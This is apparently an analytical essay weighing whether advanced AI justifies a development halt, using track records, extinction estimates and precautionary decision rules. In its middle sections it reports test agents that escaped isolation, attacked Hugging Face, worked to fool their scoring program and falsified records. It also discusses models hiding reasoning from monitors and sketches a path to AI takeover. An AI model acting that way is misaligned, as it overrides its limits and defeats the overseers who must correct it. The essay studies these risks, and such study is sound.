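Humanity's survival is some evidence that past technologies were fairly safe, though philosophers still dispute how much. Some people think it is no evidence at all, since survivors were bound to observe it. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad gives a good reason to doubt this. Fifty marksmen shoot at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to see any other result, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival would otherwise have been so unlikely.

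Even if we ignore this problem, a short record cannot rule out risks of the size people now debate. If twenty technologies had each carried a 5 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would have survived all of them about 36 per cent of the time. With two hundred such technologies, the chance of survival would be below 1 in 25,000, so the average risk must have been much lower than 5 per cent. But an average over two hundred mostly harmless inventions is a poor guide to the risk from the most dangerous one.

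The difficulty affects only disasters that leave no survivors. Famines do leave survivors, so it doesn't weaken the evidence from Ehrlich's failed forecast. Sceptics can also argue that if inventions had often come close to ending humanity, some should have killed a tenth or a half of it, and none has. This is good evidence about technologies whose accidents range from small to very large, such as reactors. It is weaker evidence about AI if, as advocates of a halt expect, a system that escaped control could go from causing minor incidents to causing human extinction with little in between.

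Survivors can also observe near misses, and nuclear weapons have produced several. Russell's odds were still probably too gloomy. If someone initially thought a 75 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk equally likely, humanity's survival to 2000 should lead them to favour the lower figure by nearly four to one, or by less if survival is weaker evidence than it seems. But Russell gave his odds the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and a forecast that is too high can still describe a real danger.

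## Whether advanced AI is a different case

Past alarms are a poor guide to AI if AI lacks whatever allowed people to survive earlier technologies. Advocates of a halt claim that advanced AI differs in five ways: it might pursue goals of its own, hide its faults, outperform the people overseeing it, help build its successors, and leave people no second chance after a failure. Each has some precedent, but no earlier technology combined all five.

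### Five claimed differences

An AI could end up with the wrong goals because it is hard to state exactly what one wants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Even a harmless-looking goal could bring a powerful system into conflict with people. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but each has a reason to control the same resources. But a system whose goal was easily satisfied, or concerned only the near future, might have little reason to seek control.

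The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to reply that an AI couldn't want us dead unless it had wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says his old arguments are among the first that occur to people and have well-known answers. One answer is that a chess program has no desire to win but still blocks its opponent's plans. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that AI wants "nothing much". That may be true of feelings, but the danger depends on whether systems work persistently towards results that nobody asked for.

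Living things are the nearest precedent for advanced AI. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar plantations, and the toads have since spread across the north of the country. Toads look for food and mates regardless of what the scientists intended, but they cannot work out what people plan to do about them, which an advanced AI might be able to do.

An AI might also hide its faults. Developers train systems partly by rewarding output that a person or a program grades highly. If a system finds a shortcut that the grader would penalise, it gets a better grade by concealing the shortcut, so training can reward concealment even if nobody intends it. Volkswagen's diesel cars hid their emissions in a similar way. Their software recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them, as regulators revealed in 2015. But Volkswagen's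 engineers wrote that software on purpose, so people at the company knew about it and investigators could find out.

Machines have long outdone their human overseers at single tasks. After IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted chess for teams of people and computers, but by about 2013 the human partner had nothing to add and so could not usefully overrule the computer. This was harmless because the computer could only play chess. AI systems now write software, argue persuasively and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and no earlier technology rivalled people at so many different tasks.

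People can oversee a system that is better than they are at some things. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, though nobody has an equally reliable way to check that a plan is safe. Gyges quotes an argument that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next. But if each step from one generation to the next has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that fifty in a row succeed is only about 60 per cent. The odds are better if people can notice and repair a failure.

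People have used computers to design better computers for decades, so AI that helps to build its successors is partly a change of degree. The change could be much greater if AI did all the work. Suppose the first such system takes a year to build the next, and each later generation takes s times as long as the one before. If s is 0.5, any number of generations will fit into two years, until physical limits intervene. If s is 1 or more, perhaps because improvements get harder to find or new chips still take years to make, the generations won't come any faster. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but nobody knows what s would be.

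Finally, a failure might leave no chance to try again. This is the least novel of the five, since igniting the atmosphere would have been just as final and releasing mirror bacteria might be. But Bethe could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, and biologists can stop their research well before they create a mirror cell. AI developers have to learn from weaker systems, which may behave well only because they have no chance of taking control.

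Swoboda and colleagues discuss an opposing view, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it deserves some weight because it goes against his earlier view.

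Losing control of AI in this way would require several of these differences to be real at once. If each of the five had an independent 80 per cent chance of being real, the chance that all were real would be 33 per cent. They aren't independent, though, since a system that can outthink its overseers can probably also deceive them. People could also use AI to kill one another even if it had no goals of its own, for instance by using it to help develop biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as a separate route to extinction. This risk is not new in kind, because earlier technologies also gave more people access to deadlier weapons.

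### Estimates for AI and for nuclear war

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and spent months trying to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in a particular danger. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Their median estimates for the period to 2100 were:

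| Outcome | Group | From AI | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Human extinction | Specialists in that danger | 3% | 0.55% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Specialists in that danger | 12% | 8% |

Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Yet the superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Going by their medians, about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. They evidently thought an AI catastrophe was much less certain than a nuclear war to leave survivors.

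The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Several prominent people have since given much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and wants to pause development now (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and says his company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

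Other estimates range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 per cent and Yann LeCun's opinion that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work led to modern AI, puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) only that the chance is "not zero". The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so their average would mean little.

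Irving chose 50 per cent to show that the most basic disputes about AI remain open, not as a precise estimate. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. In his account of how AI could kill everyone, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), a system would need to be good at hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts and coordinating many agents. He thinks companies already train for skills very close to these. This explains how a system could kill everyone, but not whether any system would try.

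Unresolved disputes are a reason to doubt every confident figure, including very low ones, but they don't support a probability of one half in particular. The estimates differ enough to change which policy is best. If going ahead is worth a tenth as much as avoiding extinction, Hubinger's estimate is above the 9 per cent threshold for a halt and the superforecasters' is far below it. Gowers is too uncertain to defend any position, but he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because cutting the risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

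### Misbehaving agents in 2026

There is now evidence as well as opinion. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on finding ways to exploit software flaws, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

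For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a program would score their tasks, so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

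This is good evidence for two of the five differences. The agents worked together for days towards something OpenAI had not asked for and tried to hide what they had done. But the reasoning the investigators read was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. Activity also fell sharply after many of the runs ended, including those of the main coordinators.

Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy because such words distract from OpenAI's poor safeguards. Someone else described the agents more plainly as trying very hard to complete their tasks and finding communication and concealment useful. Both points are fair, but the worry about loss of control remains because it never depended on malice.

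Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote separately that the attack felt more than 50 per cent of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She thought that within another six months, agents might be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company and then bring newer models into it. This is a serious warning from someone who read the records, but the remaining steps, such as hiding for months from people who are looking and then gaining military power, may be much harder than those the agents managed.

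Such behaviour is also becoming harder to detect. Companies often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before their release and found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a company cannot see how a system reached a decision, it will find such behaviour harder to notice.

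None of this comes close to showing that AI will cause extinction. Suppose someone began with a 10 per cent estimate that AI would end humanity. Suppose also that an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 90 per cent chance of happening if that estimate's outcome were coming, and a 60 per cent chance if AI were instead going to cause serious accidents that people learned to prevent. The attack should then raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Axios cites, judged that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The findings are still strong evidence against the view that AI would never act against its developers' wishes.

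### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is different in kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products, and they expect the whole process to take decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

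Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many points at which to step in. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, if an AI designed a drug in a second, people would still have to wait for patients to finish a trial.

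They therefore want governments to invest in resilience through defences across society, such as better security for the systems an attacker might target. In a later piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation, the policy of restricting a dangerous technology to a few actors, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. Their criticism is reasonable when applied to a halt that depends wholly on controlling chips.

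The Hugging Face attack fits poorly with their account of causes, because it came from a company's own tests rather than a customer's use of a product. They could answer that giving agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that properly isolating the agents would have been the kind of outside limit they recommend. But those limits would then have to cover development too, which is the stage a halt would stop.

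*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected safety concerns to delay adoption in important settings, perhaps for decades. But the American armed forces already use AI widely and many people let it answer their email, so adoption has been quick in some places where mistakes matter. It could still be slow in others, such as hospitals.

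Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that AI has passed the typical member of the public at forecasting and may match superforecasters by about the middle of 2027. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But winning a debate is much easier than persuading someone to act against their own interests, and neither prediction has clearly failed yet.

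The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they answer "We do not know" when they ask what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers. Advocates of a halt mainly fear that later period. Not knowing what it will bring is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions of doom, but it doesn't show that the period will be safe.

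Gyges, who also sees AI as a normal science, disputes the argument that developers are unlikely to find a safe AI because most possible AIs would kill everyone. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that working proteins could never have evolved because nearly all possible proteins do nothing. Developers do not pick AIs at random, just as evolution does not pick proteins at random, so counting alone does not show that a safe AI is unlikely. But natural selection tests proteins in the conditions where they have to work, whereas developers cannot safely test whether a system would seize power if it could.

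Even if AI is a normal science, that would not exempt it from a halt. Biology is a normal science, and many biologists think nobody should make mirror life. Gyges mainly attacks the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and the demand for a complete ban on AI, but many advocates of a halt accept neither.

### Whether any evidence could count against the difference

Going further than Gyges's complaint about moving goalposts, another critic charges that nobody can test the premise "AI is different", and describes three ways in which its defenders escape comparisons:

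- They say that superintelligence belongs to no group of past cases, so no track record applies to it.
- They assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle a sceptic mentions.
- They describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument requires.

On this view, sceptics' evidence from present systems never counts, because the dangerous system is always a later one. The critic thinks this is why people who share the same facts can give probabilities of 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The critic also points out that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output. If people cannot explain the past with that much evidence, the critic argues, they should not expect to predict an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

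The charge is fair against anyone who answers every objection with the word "superintelligence". The comparison with history is less convincing. Dividing the credit for a past event among many causes is often harder than foreseeing one particular result. Frisch and Peierls foresaw such a result, but they had measurements and a theory that people who reason about superintelligence mostly lack. The critic's argument applies equally to confident predictions that AI will be safe.

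One reader replied that historical data cannot settle some questions. The spread of earlier technologies, the reader argued, is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI. But the fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is poor evidence that AI won't, since they had no mechanism for doing so and AI has an obvious one. The reader saw no alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether AI could disempower humanity, and recommended humility in both directions. That is right, but humility alone is not enough to decide whether to halt AI.

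Testing the five differences separately helps, because nobody can wait to observe extinction. The premise would gain support if agents deceived people, and not only scoring programs, in tasks they could have completed honestly. It would gain more if such deception became more common in more capable models after developers had tried to train it out, or if training methods that worked on one generation kept failing on the next. The claim about runaway improvement would gain support if AI took steadily less time to produce a better successor.

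Other results would count against it. Developers might trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, correct it, and find that the correction holds in much stronger models. They could also train a model to hide something and test whether weaker models and human inspectors find it. If these inspectors kept succeeding as the gap in ability grew, the fear that AI will outdo its overseers would weaken. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask similar questions after each incident, including whether agents deceived people, whether specific training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause.

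Good behaviour in ordinary tests is weaker evidence, because a system that recognises a test might behave well only then. But an advocate who dismisses every good result for this reason makes the premise untestable, as the critics say. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on which tests a deceptive system would probably fail. Sceptics should also say what would make them worry more. Gyges, for example, accepts that far more efficient algorithms or computers would revive the worry about AI improving itself on short timescales, and that there would be more reason to worry if the technical arguments that AI can be controlled failed.

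### Worlds that have ended before

Barnett, who argues that a pause would halt most economic growth, also has a more fundamental objection to the claim that AI is different. He grants that human extinction would be new, but argues that the end of the world would not be. For hunter-gatherers 12,000 years ago, the world was their tribe and its way of life. Farming destroyed many such worlds through war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations. Humanity continued, and Barnett is glad that his ancestors accepted the change.

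Barnett thinks people today make the tribe's mistake on a larger scale by treating the human species as all that matters. He expects AIs to become a new class of thinking beings, and most of the future's friendships, discoveries and joys to occur among digital people. He predicts that humans and AIs will coexist peacefully, welcomes work that makes this more likely, and says that violence by AIs would be a terrible tragedy. But he believes that even if AIs killed us, the world would go on, as it did after the hunter-gatherers.

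This depends on three assumptions. The successors must have experiences, or something else that makes their lives matter. Their lives must also contain things worth having, which intelligence does not guarantee, since a very capable system might spend the future on something that neither it nor anyone else enjoys. And the value of the future must not depend much on whose future it is. Nobody knows whether the first assumption is true of AI systems. We can be confident that early farmers loved their children and enjoyed their food because they were the same kind of creature as the hunter-gatherers and as us, but that reason does not apply to AI.

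Suppose all three assumptions are true. Let D be the loss to everyone now alive and F the value of humanity's future. The loss from extinction is ordinarily D + F, but if AI successors would achieve a share v of that future value, it falls to D + (1 − v)F. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future could then accept a much higher risk of extinction. But even if v is 1, the loss is still D, which includes the deaths of more than eight billion people.

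Most people would reject the exchange, and the farming example shows why. If invaders killed a tribe and then lived happily on its land, their happiness did not make the killing acceptable. The tribe had not agreed to any trade, and it is easy for the invaders' descendants to be glad about it. People also care about their own children, languages and traditions, not just about how much happiness the universe contains. Barnett would call some of this parochial, and people have often widened their concern from the tribe to larger groups. But they can extend that concern to digital minds without accepting the deaths of the people they already care about.

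His argument also doesn't show that anyone should hurry. Someone who hopes for a future full of happy digital minds could still support a halt until people know how to make them safely, because minds created decades later could live just as well.

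## Rules that would stop some technologies and not others

Anyone who wants people to wait until they can make AI safely needs a rule for which technologies must wait. The likelihood version of the argument for a halt provides one that would allow the internet. But applying it to AI requires rough agreement on how likely extinction is, and estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Philosophers, lawyers and mathematicians have proposed other rules for acting under uncertainty, some of which don't use probabilities. A defender of caution can answer the parallel-technology objection with any rule that would halt AI but not the internet, as long as there is an independent reason to accept it.

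### Halt if catastrophe is possible

Most of the candidate rules are versions of the precautionary principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) starts from the philosopher Neil Manson's analysis, which divides every version into a description of the harm that counts, the amount of evidence of that harm required, and a remedy, which can be anything from more research to a ban.

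The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions of the principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the 1998 Wingspread Conference. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Turner and Hartzell complain that the Wingspread version doesn't say how much precaution is enough. A government can obey the Rio version while doing nothing, as long as it gives an excuse other than uncertainty.

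Manson's "catastrophe principle" is the most demanding version. It applies whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophic harm. If the remedy is a halt, this is the possibility version of the argument about AI. Manson compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

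A halt might also lead to catastrophe. Countries that accused each other of secretly training AI could go to war, or people could lack the AI that would have stopped an engineered plague. Nobody can rule these out either, so the catastrophe principle both requires the halt and forbids it. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached the same conclusion about universal precaution, which he says forbids every step, "including no step at all". An advocate of the halt may answer that it is much less likely than AI to end in catastrophe. That could well be true, but the answer relies on comparing probabilities, which the catastrophe principle ignores.

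Some lawyers still argue from the mere possibility of catastrophe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero", and argue that international law, including the right to life, therefore obliges states to reduce it. Their conclusion is easier to defend than a halt because they propose regulation. Weak evidence can justify a modest remedy, as when people buy smoke alarms because a fire is possible, but the catastrophe principle would impose the most drastic remedy even when the evidence is weakest.

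Turner and Hartzell point out that the obvious fix, requiring more evidence, means someone has to decide how much is enough. The rule stops nearly everything if the standard is too low, but a standard that is too high keeps it from applying when scientists are uncertain, which is when people wanted a precautionary principle.

### Prepare for the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst result is least bad. On its own, the rule is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has only a 1 per cent chance of yielding 5.

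The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would therefore use maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can know how likely the results are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- Those results are realistic.

Gardiner's conditions give plausible results for the earlier technologies, using only what people knew at the time. Nobody in 1969 had described a realistic way for a computer network to end humanity, so maximin gave no reason to stop the ARPANET. In 1939, a halt to fission research among the willing countries could have left Germany as the only country with a bomb. Because that outcome was also unacceptable, maximin did not favour a halt.

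For AI, estimates of the likelihoods are certainly unreliable and extinction is unacceptable. People disagree about how much the gains matter. A healthy, comfortable person may care little about what superintelligence could add to life, but a patient with a fatal illness may care a great deal. People also disagree about whether the danger is realistic, which is difficult to judge. Jeroen Hopster, who writes about climate uncertainty, says scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy".

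David Resnik proposes counting a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good fit with other knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, he allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Strangelets might meet that standard, in which case maximin could have stopped the collider at Brookhaven. A stricter standard would exclude them, but only by relying on a rough estimate of their likelihood, and people turn to maximin for AI because they can't make that estimate.

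Another rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. An option's regret, for each way the world might be, is how much worse it does than the best option available. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose AI is either safe, in which case halting it loses a benefit B, or lethal, in which case going ahead causes a loss L. The largest regret is B for halting and L for going ahead, so the rule recommends a halt whenever L is greater than B, whether the chance that AI is lethal is one half or one in a billion. The rule would also have halted the internet if a lethal internet had been included among the possibilities.

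*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution. It gives the example of navigation, where people use several precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. If that is right, an advocate of halting AI may have to defend a halt on its own merits rather than derive it from a general principle.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a less mechanical rule, under which we take precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. All three reasons apply to AI, but they support taking stronger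 precautions than we otherwise would, and a halt is only one of the options.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends a more specific companion rule, that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI, governments could register the large chip clusters and practise shutting them down, without yet stopping anyone. This costs much less than a halt, but it works only if people recognise the danger in time to act, which is doubtful for a system that hides its faults.

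*Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which discusses dangers that nobody can assign probabilities to and mentions AI as a possible example, is more wary of maximin. It argues that eliminating the worst case may be a mistake if doing so imposes high costs, creates uncertain risks of its own, or gives up possible "miracles". Supporters of AI hope for such miracles, but maximin leaves them out because it compares only worst cases.

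### Strict precaution against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve strict precaution for ruin, a loss so complete that no recovery or further attempt is possible. If an action might cause global ruin, they would forbid it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe. For every other danger, they would weigh harms against benefits in the ordinary way.

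They separate the cases by asking whether harm stays local or spreads through the whole system, and whether a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has what statisticians call fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. They apply strict precaution only where harm both spreads and has fat tails, as in a pandemic.

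They argue for strictness because small risks of ruin add up. If humanity takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction 10,000 times, its chance of surviving them all is about 37 per cent, and that chance falls towards zero with each further risk. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This holds if humanity keeps taking equal risks for ever, but it doesn't follow for a single risk, or for risks that shrink. If the first risk is 1 per cent and each later one is half the one before, humanity has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving all of them, however many there are.

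Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Taken literally, this brings back the catastrophe principle and its contradiction, because a halt also carries some tiny chance of ruin. They avoid the worst consequences by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the risk from one more natural variation when life has already survived trillions. But no new technology has such a record, so applying the rule to new technologies depends on which risks people consider genuine.

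Taleb and colleagues exempt only small amounts of nuclear energy from strict precaution, though people often cite their paper as exempting nuclear energy in general. They think strict precaution is inappropriate at that scale because scientists have studied the dangers extensively and the harm would be local. For large quantities they would invoke the precautionary principle, and they leave the limit to further analysis. So their rule would not have stopped the first power stations, but it might have stopped a plan to run the whole world on reactors.

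The rule also probably spares the internet. Taleb and colleagues praise it as a system that grew through small changes tested in use rather than through top-down design. They also blame growing global connection for turning local shocks into worldwide ones, and the internet is a major source of that connection. But even a worldwide failure of the network would leave people alive to repair it.

Genetically modified crops are a harder test. Taleb and colleagues place them under strict precaution because modified plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones, which nobody can undo. Farmers have now grown these crops on a huge scale for about thirty years without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would reply that a good record cannot rule out ruin, because the evidence would arrive too late. That is a fair warning about short records, but if no record can ever count as evidence of safety,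 nobody can discover that the rule has stopped something harmless. Turner and Hartzell note that supporters expect these crops to reduce hunger, so a mistaken ban would harm people.

Advanced AI fits the description of ruin better than the crops do. Software can spread worldwide within hours, and a system that permanently escaped human control would leave no chance to try again. People disagree about whether that could happen, and the distinction between local and spreading harm cannot settle the question.

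### Staking everything on one bet

Scott Alexander makes a separate argument against staking everything on a single bet in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can guess a coin flip correctly 75 per cent of the time, at double or nothing. The bet is excellent, since each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average. If the gambler stakes everything five times in a row, the average result is about $7,600. But the gambler has a 76 per cent chance of losing everything, because the chance of winning all five flips is only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent.

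The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. With a chance p of winning, long-run growth depends on

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

which is greatest when f = 2p − 1. At p = 0.75, the gambler should stake 2(0.75) − 1, or half. The most likely result of five such bets is four wins and one loss, which turns $1,000 into about $2,530.

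Alexander thinks science and technology are great bets and that society should make many of them, since it recovers from losses such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. He treats technologies that could destroy the world differently because pursuing them risks everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, some people die in accidents and the rest live in abundance. Trying ten technologies that each have a 50% chance of causing extinction leaves humanity a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

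That figure depends on the odds he chose. At a 10 per cent risk each, humanity survives all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and at 1 per cent each, about 90 per cent of the time. Repetition also matters less if AI is the only technology of its kind.

The Kelly rule can't supply the missing threshold. It recommends staking everything only when winning is certain, so if extinction means losing the whole stake, the rule forbids any chance of extinction, just as the catastrophe principle does. Alexander says people may sometimes take such risks. His example is the first vaccination, which he says had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody. He excuses it because the chance was so small, so his rule also relies on a probability.

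Some of his readers objected that the Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which not every gambler wants to do. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should stake everything on each favourable bet, even though he would almost certainly end up with nothing. So a rational person doesn't have to follow the rule. But few people value humanity's survival in a way that would justify betting it again and again until it was almost certainly lost.

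Another reader thought the Kelly rule recommended the opposite policy. The rule tells gamblers to divide their money into many bets and to raise the stakes when they win. In this reader's view, a chess program was one bet on AI and ChatGPT was another, so developers should do some research, see how it goes and then do more. This is good advice as long as each loss is partial. But nobody knows which system would be the first to put everything at stake, and gamblers can't follow the Kelly rule without knowing how much they are betting.

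Refusing a technology can also mean betting everything. One reader argued that people can pursue a technology gradually while studying its dangers, but that giving it up is absolute and makes sense only if they are certain it will be bad. That standard is too high, since people reasonably decline gambles without being certain they would lose. A temporary halt, unlike extinction, can also be reversed. But the argument does count against a permanent halt. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year from other causes, and safe AI would remove it. Over a century without AI, the risk would add up to 18 per cent, so anyone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent should prefer to build it. Alexander agrees that it would be "pretty depressing" if humanity never tried to create AI and eventually died of something else.

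### The price of a year's delay

The choice is rarely between building a technology now and never building it, so it helps to compare the harms and benefits of a one-year delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a population of about 8.3 billion. If a new technology would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay would therefore save as many lives on average as it loses if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

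The benefits need not arrive immediately for this to hold. If doctors needed ten years to turn the technology into treatments, delaying it by a year would still postpone the treatments by a year. But the result is sensitive to other assumptions. Each row after the first in this table changes one of them:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| The technology prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
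| It prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| Preventing a death adds 10 years of life, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| Going ahead after the delay still carries a 50% risk of extinction | 0.37 points |
| Extinction also prevents ten future lives for every present one | 0.07 points |

The 50 per cent row is lower because half of the people who die while waiting would have died anyway. Most realistic changes lower the figure, which favours delay. A halt that allowed medical AI to continue would lower it further, since patients would lose only the benefits that require the halted systems.

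A delay can also let other dangers accumulate. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks such as nuclear war continue in the meantime. If the only goal is to minimise the total chance of existential catastrophe, one should delay whenever another year cuts the risk from AI by more than it adds from other sources.

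McAleese guessed in 2022 that superintelligence built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter, because they add only about 0.0001 points a year, but war and engineered pathogens matter more. If research removed one point a year, delay would pass even the 0.75-point test, with a quarter of a point to spare for other dangers. But the guess is very uncertain, and delay would fail the test if research removed only half a point a year.

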